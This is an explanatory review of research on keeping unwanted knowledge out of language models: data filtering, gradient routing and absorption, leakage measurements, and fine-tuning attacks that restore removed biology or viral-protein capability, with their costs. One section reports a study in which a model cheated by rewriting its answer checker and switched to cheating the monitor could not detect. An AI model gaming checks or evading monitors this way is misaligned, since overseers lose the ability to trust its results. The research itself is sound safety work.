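Deletion and gradient routing both depend on a classifier to find the forget-domain text, and every classifier misses some of it. A filter leaves a missed document in the training data as ordinary text, with w = 1 and a mask of all ones, so every parameter can learn from it. Even a small amount of missed text may be enough for a model to learn some of the unwanted capability. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Researchers could get some basic French out of it even though its training documents were in English and only occasionally quoted a few words of French.

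Under routing, a missed document can also update every parameter. But if the dedicated parameters have already specialised in the forget domain, most of the learning may happen in them, and ablating them then removes it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

### Why the dedicated parameters might absorb missed text

Cloud and colleagues propose that labelled text creates useful features in the dedicated parameters, and that these features also help to predict related unlabelled text. The model would then make smaller errors on the unlabelled text, which would produce smaller gradients, so the shared parameters would learn little from it.

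For example, suppose a model's output is s + d, where s comes from the shared parameters and d from the dedicated ones. The correct output on forget-domain text is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Labelled text has already raised d to 0.9, while s is still 0. An unlabelled document then produces an error of only 0.1. Training raises s and d equally until the error disappears, so s ends at 0.05, which is the model's output after ablation. A filtered model has no d, so the same document can eventually raise s to 1.

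The order of training matters in this example. If the unlabelled document came first, s and d would each rise to 0.5, and half of the knowledge would survive ablation. Absorption therefore needs enough labelled text early in training. Nardo (2025) acknowledges in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that it also needs enough dedicated parameters to hold the knowledge.

The experiment with children's stories about trees supports this account. When Cloud and colleagues removed some of the labels at random, routing raised the forget-domain loss more than filtering did. Nardo puts the increases at about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering with half of the forget-domain stories labelled, and at about 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter labelled. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

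An older design called DEMix did much worse in the same experiment. It has one MLP for forget-domain text and another for everything else, and it runs only one at a time. Unlabelled stories about trees went through the general MLP, so the specialised one played no part in learning them. Ablating the specialised MLP raised the forget-domain loss only when every story had a label. The proposed mechanism predicts this, because the dedicated parameters cannot reduce errors on text that never passes through them.

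### Where the gradients go

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in their model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. They ran new stories through the trained model without any masking, as if the stories had no labels. For each group of parameters, they then calculated the relative gradient norm:

> size of the gradient ÷ size of the parameters

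Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the dedicated parameters than in the shared ones, and English text did the opposite. The dedicated parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English, and these results are all consistent with absorption.

The shared parameters' gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so if gradient size determined what these parameters learned, unlabelled Spanish should have taught them a good deal. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too, and that Spanish text may move the shared parameters in directions that do little to improve the model's Spanish, but they did not test this.

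A relative measure can also hide large changes in the bigger group. Suppose the shared parameters have a total size of 100 and the dedicated ones 10. A 1% change then moves the shared parameters by 1.0, while a 3% change moves the dedicated ones by only 0.3. The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels, so the result shows where gradients from unlabelled text go once the parameters have fully specialised, but not how well they specialise when many labels are missing.

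A commenter on Nardo's post raised a related worry that earlier layers might gradually learn the same knowledge, because gradients from unlabelled text pass back to them through the dedicated parameters. The commenter estimated about a 63% chance that a routed network would still learn significantly more than a filtered one, and suggested blocking gradients from passing back beyond the dedicated parameters. Shilov and colleagues later found the reverse on Spanish, where the ablated model had a higher loss than the filtered one whenever labels were missing. Despite this worse performance, the ablated model's earlier layers could still contain useful features that it has no way to use.

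### Measuring leakage

To measure how much the shared parameters learn from missed text, Shilov and colleagues compared the ablated model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. Each ordinary model read all the English stories plus a certain number of Spanish tokens. The researchers plotted the Spanish loss against that number and found the point on the curve that matched the ablated model. Leakage is

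> Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed model's training

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.007. If a filter missed the same text, a model trained on the filtered data would have a leakage of 1 by definition, because it would learn from those tokens just as an ordinary model does.

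The researchers repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Leakage was consistently lower in larger models. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The dedicated group had one attention head and 64 neurons per block at every size, so its share of the model shrank as the model grew. The dedicated parameters still seem to have had enough room at this scale.

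Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. The number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow, which suggests that filters for larger models must miss a smaller fraction of the data. But leakage is also a fraction, and the models with 64 million parameters trained on about eight times as much text as those with 8 million. If classifiers miss the same share of the text at both sizes, leakage must fall eightfold just to keep the equivalent number of Spanish tokens constant.

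The leakage figures may also be too low. The researchers usually correct for Spanish words that ablation makes artificially unlikely, but they left this correction out to make model sizes easier to compare. Without it, any artificial rise in the loss would make the ablated model look as if it had learned from fewer tokens. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate, because much of its vocabulary never appears in the English stories.

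### Biology in Wikipedia

The same team also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Wikipedia's automatic classifier gave each article a single topic. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles on medicine or chemistry can also contain plenty of biology, so the researchers did not have to add labelling errors themselves.

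The researchers compared routing with two filters. The weak filter deleted only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also deleted those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the baseline, so they got more training on the remaining articles. For routing, the researchers used SGTM and left 90% of the non-biology articles unlabelled.

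The table gives the share of the unfiltered baseline's compute that would produce the same loss, so a low figure is better for biology and a high figure is better elsewhere:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM left the model knowing the least biology and preserved much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The model apparently learned some medicine from articles that the strict filter deleted, while retaining less of their biology than it did with the weak filter. The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens rather than caused by a few extreme failures. The results were similar when military history and warfare replaced biology.

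Suppressing gradients made the model slightly worse than the baseline on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues put the extra compute at 5% in some places and 6% in others. The performance gap between suppression and filtering is larger, because the filtered models did better than the baseline on these subjects.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off because it had a higher biology loss at any given loss on other subjects. But they compare the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in training, and a developer would normally release the finished filtered model. The finished weak-filter model was much better than SGTM at medicine and the other related subjects, though its biology knowledge was equivalent to training with 5% of the baseline's compute, compared with 1% for SGTM. Many developers might prefer the weak filter if they could not tolerate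 a large drop in medical knowledge.

SGTM also lost its advantage over filtering when biology text could update some of the shared parameters. Two versions that allowed this performed better on other subjects but had worse trade-offs than either filter. Strict masking leaves the complete model poor at biology, so a developer who wants to give trusted users a model that is good at biology may lose the advantage over filtering.

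### Removing half the labels

GRAM, which gives each forget domain its own removable module, allows more shared learning than strict SGTM. Roland and colleagues tested whether it could still cope with missing labels. They removed the labels from half of a 400-million-parameter model's training data, keeping the same four forget domains as in their main test. On unlabelled text, the core and all four modules made predictions together, and all learned from the text. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as general text.

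| Method | Compute ratio on general text | On forget domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules ablated | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA, adapters removed | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Filtering out half of the forget-domain text achieved little, because the model could learn most of the subject from the other half. GRAM removed considerably more of the model's ability in the subject. A broad loss of ability cannot explain most of this difference, since GRAM's ratio on general text was 0.96. In a blog post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues write that the modules for other subjects learned far less from unlabelled text than the relevant module did.

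The researchers had to change GRAM's design to get good performance in this test. They shrank the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's size and made each module 1.25% of that size, compared with 10% in their main experiment. They attribute the result to absorption but did not examine the mechanism directly.

The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative. A developer with labels for a random half of the data could train a classifier on them, run it on the other half, and delete the unwanted documents it finds. If the missing labels were random, the two halves would contain the same kinds of documents, and the classifier would probably find most of the remaining forget-domain text. The Spanish experiment has the same limitation, since even a basic language detector can find unlabelled Spanish. Removing labels at random is a convenient way to test absorption, but the unwanted documents left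 after this filtering would be the ones a real classifier misses.

Readers also criticised the first gradient routing paper for lacking simple baselines. One commenter asked for three comparisons: fine-tuning on retain-domain text alone, combining that with gradient ascent on the forget domain, and using unlearning methods designed for cases where only part of the unwanted data is known. The researchers replied that they had run their procedure without routing, and that fine-tuning on retain-domain text then had a negligible effect. They considered RMU, an unlearning method, an adequate stand-in for methods such as gradient ascent. They had not known about the methods for partly known data and agreed that the comparison would be interesting, but doubted that such methods could remove a capability as broad as virology.

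The first reply is convincing because it isolates the effect of routing. The third comparison matters more when labels are missing, but it was not part of the Wikipedia experiment or GRAM's test with half the labels.

### Lowering the filter's threshold

A developer with a poor classifier can also make the filter more aggressive. Rathi and Radford first measured how much poor labels matter by randomly reversing some of their classifier's decisions about medical tokens. The original classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Reversing one decision in ten raises this to

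> 1 − (0.89 × 0.9) − (0.11 × 0.1) = 0.188

or about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less damage once the rate was already high.

They then found that an imperfect classifier can still filter well if the developer lowers the score at which it flags a token. A lower threshold catches more medical text but also deletes more useful text. As an illustration, take 100 million tokens, of which 10 million are medical:

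| Threshold | Medical tokens caught | Other tokens deleted | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 5% | 2.0 million | 85.5 million |
| Low | 99% | 40% | 0.1 million | 54 million |

The lower threshold leaves one-twentieth as much medical text but removes another 31.5 million useful tokens. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better balance between medical and other knowledge as the models grew. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the retain domain from the remaining text. But at any given size, aggressive filtering also made models worse at everything else. The approach therefore suits developers who have plenty of compute and data.

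How much deleting too much data harms a model depends on which subjects are close to the forget domain. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted more than 8% of documents, many of them harmless, with little effect on general ability. The strict filter on Wikipedia, a cruder form of over-deletion, reduced the model's performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental science to the level of a baseline with a third of the compute. A biology company would notice that loss far more than someone who wanted help with French.

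Shilov and colleagues come closest to comparing filtering and SGTM directly. In the Spanish experiment, they varied both the share of Spanish the classifier caught and the share of English it wrongly flagged. Filtering matched SGTM's removal of Spanish only when the classifier caught all of it. SGTM's advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM was usually worse at English, although the difference shrank as the classifier got worse. These results suggest that an aggressive filter can do about as well as routing when it catches nearly everything, and that routing is more useful when no threshold achieves this without discarding too much useful data.

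### Errors that follow a pattern

Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A medical classifier trained mostly on hospital records might catch nearly every article on surgery but miss dentistry altogether. Lowering the threshold may not help much if the classifier scores dentistry articles the same as carpentry articles.

Absorption should also be weaker in this case. In the earlier example, the dedicated parameters had learned to supply 0.9 of the correct output. Suppose that, after learning from the rest of medicine, they supply only 0.3 of the correct output on dentistry. The error is then 0.7, and training raises s and d by 0.35 each. After ablation, the model keeps 0.35 of the correct output on dentistry, seven times as much as when the gaps were random.

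Some experiments show that routing can also affect unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues routed the token for "California" to a single position in a model's activations and found that tokens for Oregon, Colorado and Texas also became associated with that position. In their virology experiment, routing 20 common tokens affected the model's predictions of other words in virology papers. But these other words appear alongside the routed ones or in similar contexts, so an unlabelled subfield with its own vocabulary would be a harder test.

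The Wikipedia experiment comes closer, because its classifier systematically missed biology that appeared in articles on other subjects. SGTM still left the model with less biology knowledge than the weak filter did, using the same labels. However, the researchers measured the average loss over articles labelled as biology. If the loss is 3.5 on most biology but 2.5 on a missed subfield that makes up 5% of the test, the average is 3.45. A developer who saw only the average would probably not notice that the model had learned the subfield well.

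The most deliberate test of systematic errors is a 2026 reinforcement learning study of reward hacking by Ward, Hu and colleagues. An eight-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the program that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the checker with one that always passed, removing a rule from the checker, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model switched to removing the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Before ablation, the model trained with routing used the detectable kind in up to 38% of attempts. Ablation reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero.

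The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training, so this result does not show that the removable adapter absorbed them. The model already had a way to earn the reward, and routing did not discourage its use. Six smaller experiments provide better evidence. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor always missed "indeed". Ordinary training taught the model to use both words often, while routing suppressed both. In these experiments, the researchers also penalised detected cheating by the ablated model, so routing was not the only thing suppressing the cheating.

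Knowledge may be harder to contain than cheating. A model that has found one way to cheat gains little from learning another that earns the same reward. But a model that has learned surgery still lowers its loss by learning dentistry, and will do so whenever it trains on text about it. A more direct test for pretraining would remove the labels from one whole subfield and measure the ablated model's performance on that subfield alone.

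Filtering can also partly correct systematic errors. Rathi and Radford used a weak classifier to label text, then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one on single tokens, so it had corrected some of the mistakes, but it was consistently less accurate on whole documents. They also trained a token classifier on labels for entire sentences or documents. It was only slightly worse as a filter than one trained on detailed labels, though the difference grew with model size.

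Classifiers detect text about a subject, but a model may gain a capability from text that does not appear to be about that subject. Rathi and Radford warn that a filter could therefore miss some influential tokens. They mention routing as a possible alternative because it also relies on what the model has learned, not only on an outside classifier. It is unknown whether the dedicated parameters would absorb such tokens, since researchers would first have to identify them.

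### Whether the protection justifies the cost

Nardo argues that routing is better than filtering, partly because of absorption and partly because a developer can choose which modules to leave on. Nardo also suggests gradually weakening a module to study how the model uses the knowledge in it. For example, a developer could remove what a model knows about safety tests and see whether it behaves differently during a test.

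Sanderson replied that the leading AI companies will probably choose the method that performs better, and that routing performs worse, although the difference was not huge. Cloud and colleagues had already named this loss of performance as the most likely reason routing could fail, and reported that their early version needed careful tuning. Later versions have reduced the penalty to around 5% of compute in the Wikipedia experiment and a compute ratio of 0.96 in GRAM's test with half the labels. That is still a substantial expense for a company whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if a better classifier would catch most of the same text for less money.

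## How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on the forget domain in two ways. It can unlock latent knowledge, or it can teach the model the subject. The total improvement is roughly

> knowledge unlocked + knowledge taught

An attacker doesn't care which of the two happens, although unlocking usually takes less training. The distinction also affects how to interpret an experiment. If the fine-tuning text is unrelated to the forget domain, the second term is close to zero, and any recovery must come from knowledge the model already had. If the text is from the forget domain, both terms can contribute. Researchers can separate them by testing the model on facts that aren't in the fine-tuning text, as in the T and V test, or by giving the same training to a model that was never taught the domain.

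### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their *Deep Ignorance* models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, much as a company might innocently adapt a model to its own documents. They compared filtered models with an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that is applied after training.

Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to turn the activations for forget-domain text at right angles to their original direction, while leaving the activations for harmless text unchanged. Suppose a layer originally produced the activations (3, 4) for a question about a virus, and the next layer measures how far they point in that direction by taking their dot product with (3, 4). The original result is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. If the adapters turn the activations to (−4, 3), the result is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, and the next layer gets no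 usable signal. The researchers also tested a stronger version, in which they disturbed the model's activations during training to provoke unwanted answers and trained the model to resist these disturbances.

Both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working once fine-tuning on WikiText began, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Since the filtered models learned nothing measurable about the forget domain from WikiText, the circuit-broken models can hardly have learned much from it either, so the knowledge they recovered must have been latent. Doshi and Cooper Stickland similarly found that training on ordinary web text restored the biology knowledge RMU had suppressed.

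O'Brien and colleagues tried a second attack that could teach a model just as little. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered other questions. This worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests. That seems likely, since models can guess many of these answers from the options alone.

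### Three hundred million tokens about the forget domain

For their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the forget domain for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This was two passes through about 150 million tokens of text. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its parameters and twice through LoRA adapters, and averaged the results. Mixing in harmless text did not make the attack stronger.

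The filtered models resisted this attack better than any of the post-hoc safeguards. Other researchers had usually undone such safeguards within several hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues describe the improvement as more than tenfold. The 10,000-step figure is the length of the longest attack they tried, and they do not report a point at which the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered baseline.

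They also acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. It is only about 0.06% of each model's pretraining text. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

The researchers tried to make reteaching harder by training filtered models on false information about the subject. They used a commercial language model to rewrite papers from the forget domain, adding either subtle errors or constant references to school-level cell biology, and included the results in the final phase of pretraining. The models then seemed to learn the true material slightly more slowly, but the gain was not convincing. The false documents also often raised scores on the test questions, perhaps because even inaccurate biology helps a model recognise a plausible answer. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model added at most slight protection against fine-tuning.

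### Deletion and routing under the same attack

Shilov and colleagues compared deletion and routing by fine-tuning their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each model's biology loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline. The ablated SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps (85 million tokens), while a model unlearned with RMU took only 50 (13 million tokens).

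These numbers are large relative to the biology text the baseline had learned from. About 137 million of its 3.7 billion training tokens, or 3.7%, came from biology articles. To restore the SGTM model, an attacker had to supply two-thirds as much biology text as the training set contained, which is close to teaching the subject again. Restoring the RMU model took only a tenth of the training set's amount. The difference between 325 and 350 steps means little, since every count is a multiple of 25 and the researchers probably measured the loss only every 25 steps.

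SGTM's good result could come from its slightly weaker general performance, since a weaker model might learn everything more slowly. To check, the researchers repeated the attack on earlier versions of the filtered models, saved after 8,000 or 8,500 of roughly 9,700 training steps. These versions had slightly higher general loss than the finished SGTM model. SGTM still took about as many steps to recover as the weakly filtered model, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for about the first 100 steps.

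General weakness therefore cannot explain most of SGTM's resistance. But the check does not show that routing is better than deletion. The SGTM model started with a higher biology loss than the weakly filtered model and lost this advantage early in the attack. Shilov and colleagues infer that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially and the rest much more thoroughly. Fine-tuning probably unlocked a small part of the recovered knowledge and retaught most of it.

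### A small attack on removable modules

Roland and colleagues used a much smaller attack on their 800-million-parameter models. For each forget domain, they fine-tuned on the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss. They then calculated the compute ratio.

Filtered models, GRAM models with the module ablated, and filtered models without their LoRA adapters all resisted the fine-tuning attack about equally well. MaxEnt, a maximum-entropy unlearning method, made the knowledge appear largely absent before the attack, but fine-tuning reversed most of that effect.

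Half a million tokens is just over 1% of the text on each domain in the unfiltered baseline's training data. Fine-tuning on that much text can bring back knowledge a model still has but can't teach it much that is new, so the experiment mostly measures how much knowledge remained after training. The results are good evidence that GRAM leaves little latent knowledge behind, even though half of the forget-domain batches also updated the core. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could recover. Roland and colleagues describe the budget as a model of a limited adversary and expect that a larger budget would restore some of the capability even in a filtered model.

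More modules made the separation slightly less robust. In the experiments with children's stories, the compute ratio after the attack rose modestly as the number of removable topics grew from 4 to 20, but it stayed well below the ratio for topics the developer had kept.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline. For each model, they searched for the settings that restored performance in the fewest steps, so that no method would look more robust because of poorly chosen settings. Among the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many.

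Loss masking resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering, even though it leaves medical words in the input. The document filter had missed a great deal of medical text, so its model had more medical knowledge before fine-tuning began. But restoring the knowledge took more than four times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after loss masking, although both methods used the same labels. This fits the suspicion that loss masking leaves some knowledge latent.

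The differences between the methods were much smaller after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the slowdown on medical text was more than 200 times as large for token removal as for document filtering. The amount of fine-tuning needed to bring the knowledge back differed only about ninefold between the two.

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a loss of 10.73 on medical text, around three times that of the token-removal model, so it appeared to have by far the least medical knowledge. Its loss then fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

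### Restoring a filtered protein model

The least encouraging evidence comes from protein language models, which treat a protein as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, they learn to fill in hidden letters. Scientists can use them to estimate, for example, whether a mutation would damage a protein. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, and one concern is that somebody could use them to help design a dangerous virus.

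In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter deleted all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the training sequences. The models became noticeably worse at viral proteins, while their loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008.

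Deleting viral proteins from the training data had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

Fine-tuning on the deleted sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was the 3-billion-parameter model, which needed 14–24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to predict viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart. The researchers convert this to 12–20 hours on one high-end chip, or $47–79. The attack also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but not by enough to deter an attacker. In the 650-million-parameter models,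 it raised the loss on those proteins by 0.011–0.026 while closing a gap in loss of 0.36–0.44 on viral ones.

Fine-tuning on permitted data also recovered some ability. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, enough to close 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. The filtered model had mostly learned to predict the effects of mutations in general, so the result is only weak evidence of latent knowledge about viruses.

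The researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size, for less than a third of the training steps the original protein models received. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more from filtering and need more fine-tuning to recover.

### What an attack costs

The protein researchers also estimated the cost of the main *Deep Ignorance* attack. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two chips, which the protein researchers took to cover all four fine-tuning runs. A single run that updates every parameter would then need about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Allowing some margin, they estimated the cost at under $100.

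This is the compute used to run the attack. The study describes it as the compute needed to reverse the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues did not report a full recovery. Pretraining took five days on 128 chips, or 15,360 chip-hours, about 1,500 times as much as the attack.

These prices leave out the cost of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues think that text may become the main obstacle, because an attacker needs a large amount of accurate material and must be able to recognise it. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. A truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which is a fairly harmless substitute. But nobody knows how good the text has to be for the attack to work.

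Getting data for fine-tuning is a much smaller obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The protein researchers therefore conclude that developers may have to control access to the models or to the data. They are somewhat encouraged that the models could infer little about one family of viruses from the others, since restricting the data on a family would then limit what a model can do with that family.

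Rathi and Radford point out that recovery with little fine-tuning also helps developers who want to add the knowledge back for trusted users. Developers have an advantage over attackers because they already have the removed text and plenty of computing power.

### Why the reported budgets differ so widely

| Study | Forget domain and model size | Method | Forget-domain text in the attack | Result |
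|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazard-related biology, 6.9 billion | Document filtering | 305 million tokens | More resistant than post-hoc safeguards; no recovery point given |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | SGTM | 92 million | Matched baseline |
| | | Strict filter | 92 million | Matched baseline |
| | | Weak filter | 85 million | Matched baseline |
| | | RMU | 13 million | Matched baseline |
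| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, 1.8 billion | Document filtering | 1.5 × RMU's | Matched baseline |
| | | Loss masking | 3 × RMU's | Matched baseline |
| | | Token removal | 13 × RMU's | Matched baseline |
| Roland and colleagues | Four technical domains, 800 million | Filtering, GRAM, LoRA | 0.5 million per domain | Little recovery |
| | | MaxEnt | 0.5 million per domain | Mostly recovered |
| Protein study | Viral proteins, 3 billion | Filtering | Up to 1.4 billion | Matched baseline for $47–79 |

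The fine-tuning budgets range from half a million tokens to more than a billion, and in *DETER* a filtered model recovered after just 0.10 million. O'Brien and colleagues and Roland and colleagues each chose a budget and measured how much knowledge the attack recovered, so their figures don't show how many tokens full recovery takes. The others kept training until the model matched the baseline.

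The researchers also used different criteria for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, which depend on particular facts that the attacker's text may not contain. Most of the others measured the loss on forget-domain text, which also depends on style and common phrases. The baseline's loss is harder to match if the baseline was trained on text similar to the test text. Shilov and colleagues' baseline was trained on Wikipedia biology articles and tested on more of them. Rathi and Radford's baseline was trained on educational web pages but tested on medical papers. A model fine-tuned on medical papers could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning as much medicine as the baseline had learned.

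A weak filter leaves an attacker with less to restore. Rathi and Radford's document filter let through many partly medical documents, which helps to explain why its model resisted only 1.5 times as long as RMU. The *Deep Ignorance* filters were much more aggressive. But a stricter filter does not always add much protection. In the Wikipedia experiment, recovery took only 8% more fine-tuning with the strict filter than with the weak one.

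Larger models need more fine-tuning because a larger baseline contains more knowledge, which leaves more to restore. Filtered protein models with 35 million parameters or fewer had recovered by the first measurement, after less than 0.04 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning.

Even the token counts do not measure quite the same thing. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* include every passage twice, while the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment leave out an equal amount of non-biology text that the models were also trained on during the attack. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. In every study that included a post-hoc method, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, by a factor that ranged from 1.5 to more than 10.

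### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the knowledge. The share fell for every method, but fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering grew with model size. The protein study found that the share rose with model size, and describes this as contrary to Rathi and Radford's result.

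The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers scaled pretraining differently. A training token costs about the same in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the share is simply the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. Suppose that recovery takes a number of tokens proportional to Nᵏ, where N is the number of parameters. The share then grows in proportion to

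> Nᵏ if every model has the same amount of pretraining text
>
> Nᵏ⁻¹ if the amount of pretraining text grows in proportion to N

The protein models all trained on about 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, roughly in proportion to their size. Larger models need more fine-tuning in both cases, but for any k between 0 and 1, the share rises with model size for the protein models and falls for Rathi and Radford's.

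The protein results suggest that k is in this range. Recovery took 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs with 150 million parameters and 4.1–4.6 with 650 million, or 9 to 16 times as much. Processing each token takes about 4.3 times as much compute in the larger model, so recovery took 2.2 to 3.7 times as many tokens. If the pretraining text had also grown 4.3-fold, the share would have fallen, as Rathi and Radford found.

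The evidence is less clear for the largest protein model, which uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model. Recovery with the same number of tokens would therefore take about 17–19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14–24. Recovery certainly took more computation, but it may not have taken more tokens.

Roland and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning attack at half a million tokens for filtered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the larger models recovered a smaller fraction of the baseline's performance. The attack also shrank relative to the baseline's training data, from about 20% of the text on each forget domain for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. The trend is consistent with larger models needing more fine-tuning in absolute terms, but it doesn't show how fast that amount grows.

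All these comparisons use an unfiltered model of the same size as the target, and that target rises as models grow. The larger protein models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they took longer to recover because filtering had put them further behind. An attacker who needs only a certain level of ability doesn't have to match a large baseline, and might reach that level sooner by starting from a larger filtered model. As models grow, the fine-tuning needed to reach a given level of ability could therefore fall even while the fine-tuning needed for a full recovery rises.

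## Giving unwanted data less weight, or training against it

A developer can keep forget-domain text instead of deleting it, and give it either a small positive weight or a negative weight in the update rule. Researchers compared several of these options on unwanted behaviour, such as offensive language, before anyone tried using negative weights throughout pretraining to keep a model from learning a subject like medicine.

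### Early experiments on unwanted behaviour

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive text, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks a common style guide. They expected the models to lose useful abilities if all such text were deleted, so they looked for ways to keep it without teaching the models to imitate it. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code a reward R, which was close to zero for harmless text and negative for unwanted text.

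Most of their methods amount to a choice of w for the unwanted text:

| Method | What the developer does with unwanted text | w |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes documents with a low average reward | 0 |
| Reward weighting | Counts a sentence less if its reward is lower | exp(R/β), between 0 and 1 |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to give its tokens a lower probability | −α × p/(1 − p) |
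| Conditional training | Puts a label in front that marks the sentence as bad | 1 |

The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 0.5, a sentence scored as certainly offensive (R = −1) gets a weight of about 0.14.

Unlikelihood training uses the penalty −α log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted token and α sets the overall strength. The gradient of this penalty is the ordinary gradient multiplied by w = −αp/(1 − p). With α = 1, w is −1 when p is 0.5 but only about −0.05 when p is 0.05, so the pressure fades as the model stops predicting the token. In plain gradient ascent, w stays at −1 however unlikely the token becomes.

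Conditional training gave the best results overall. The model learns from all the text, with each sentence labeled good or bad, and the developer then starts every output with the good label. This cut the average offensiveness score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was also among the most effective methods, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Reward weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the models noticeably worse in general. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive language but poorly on the other two tasks.

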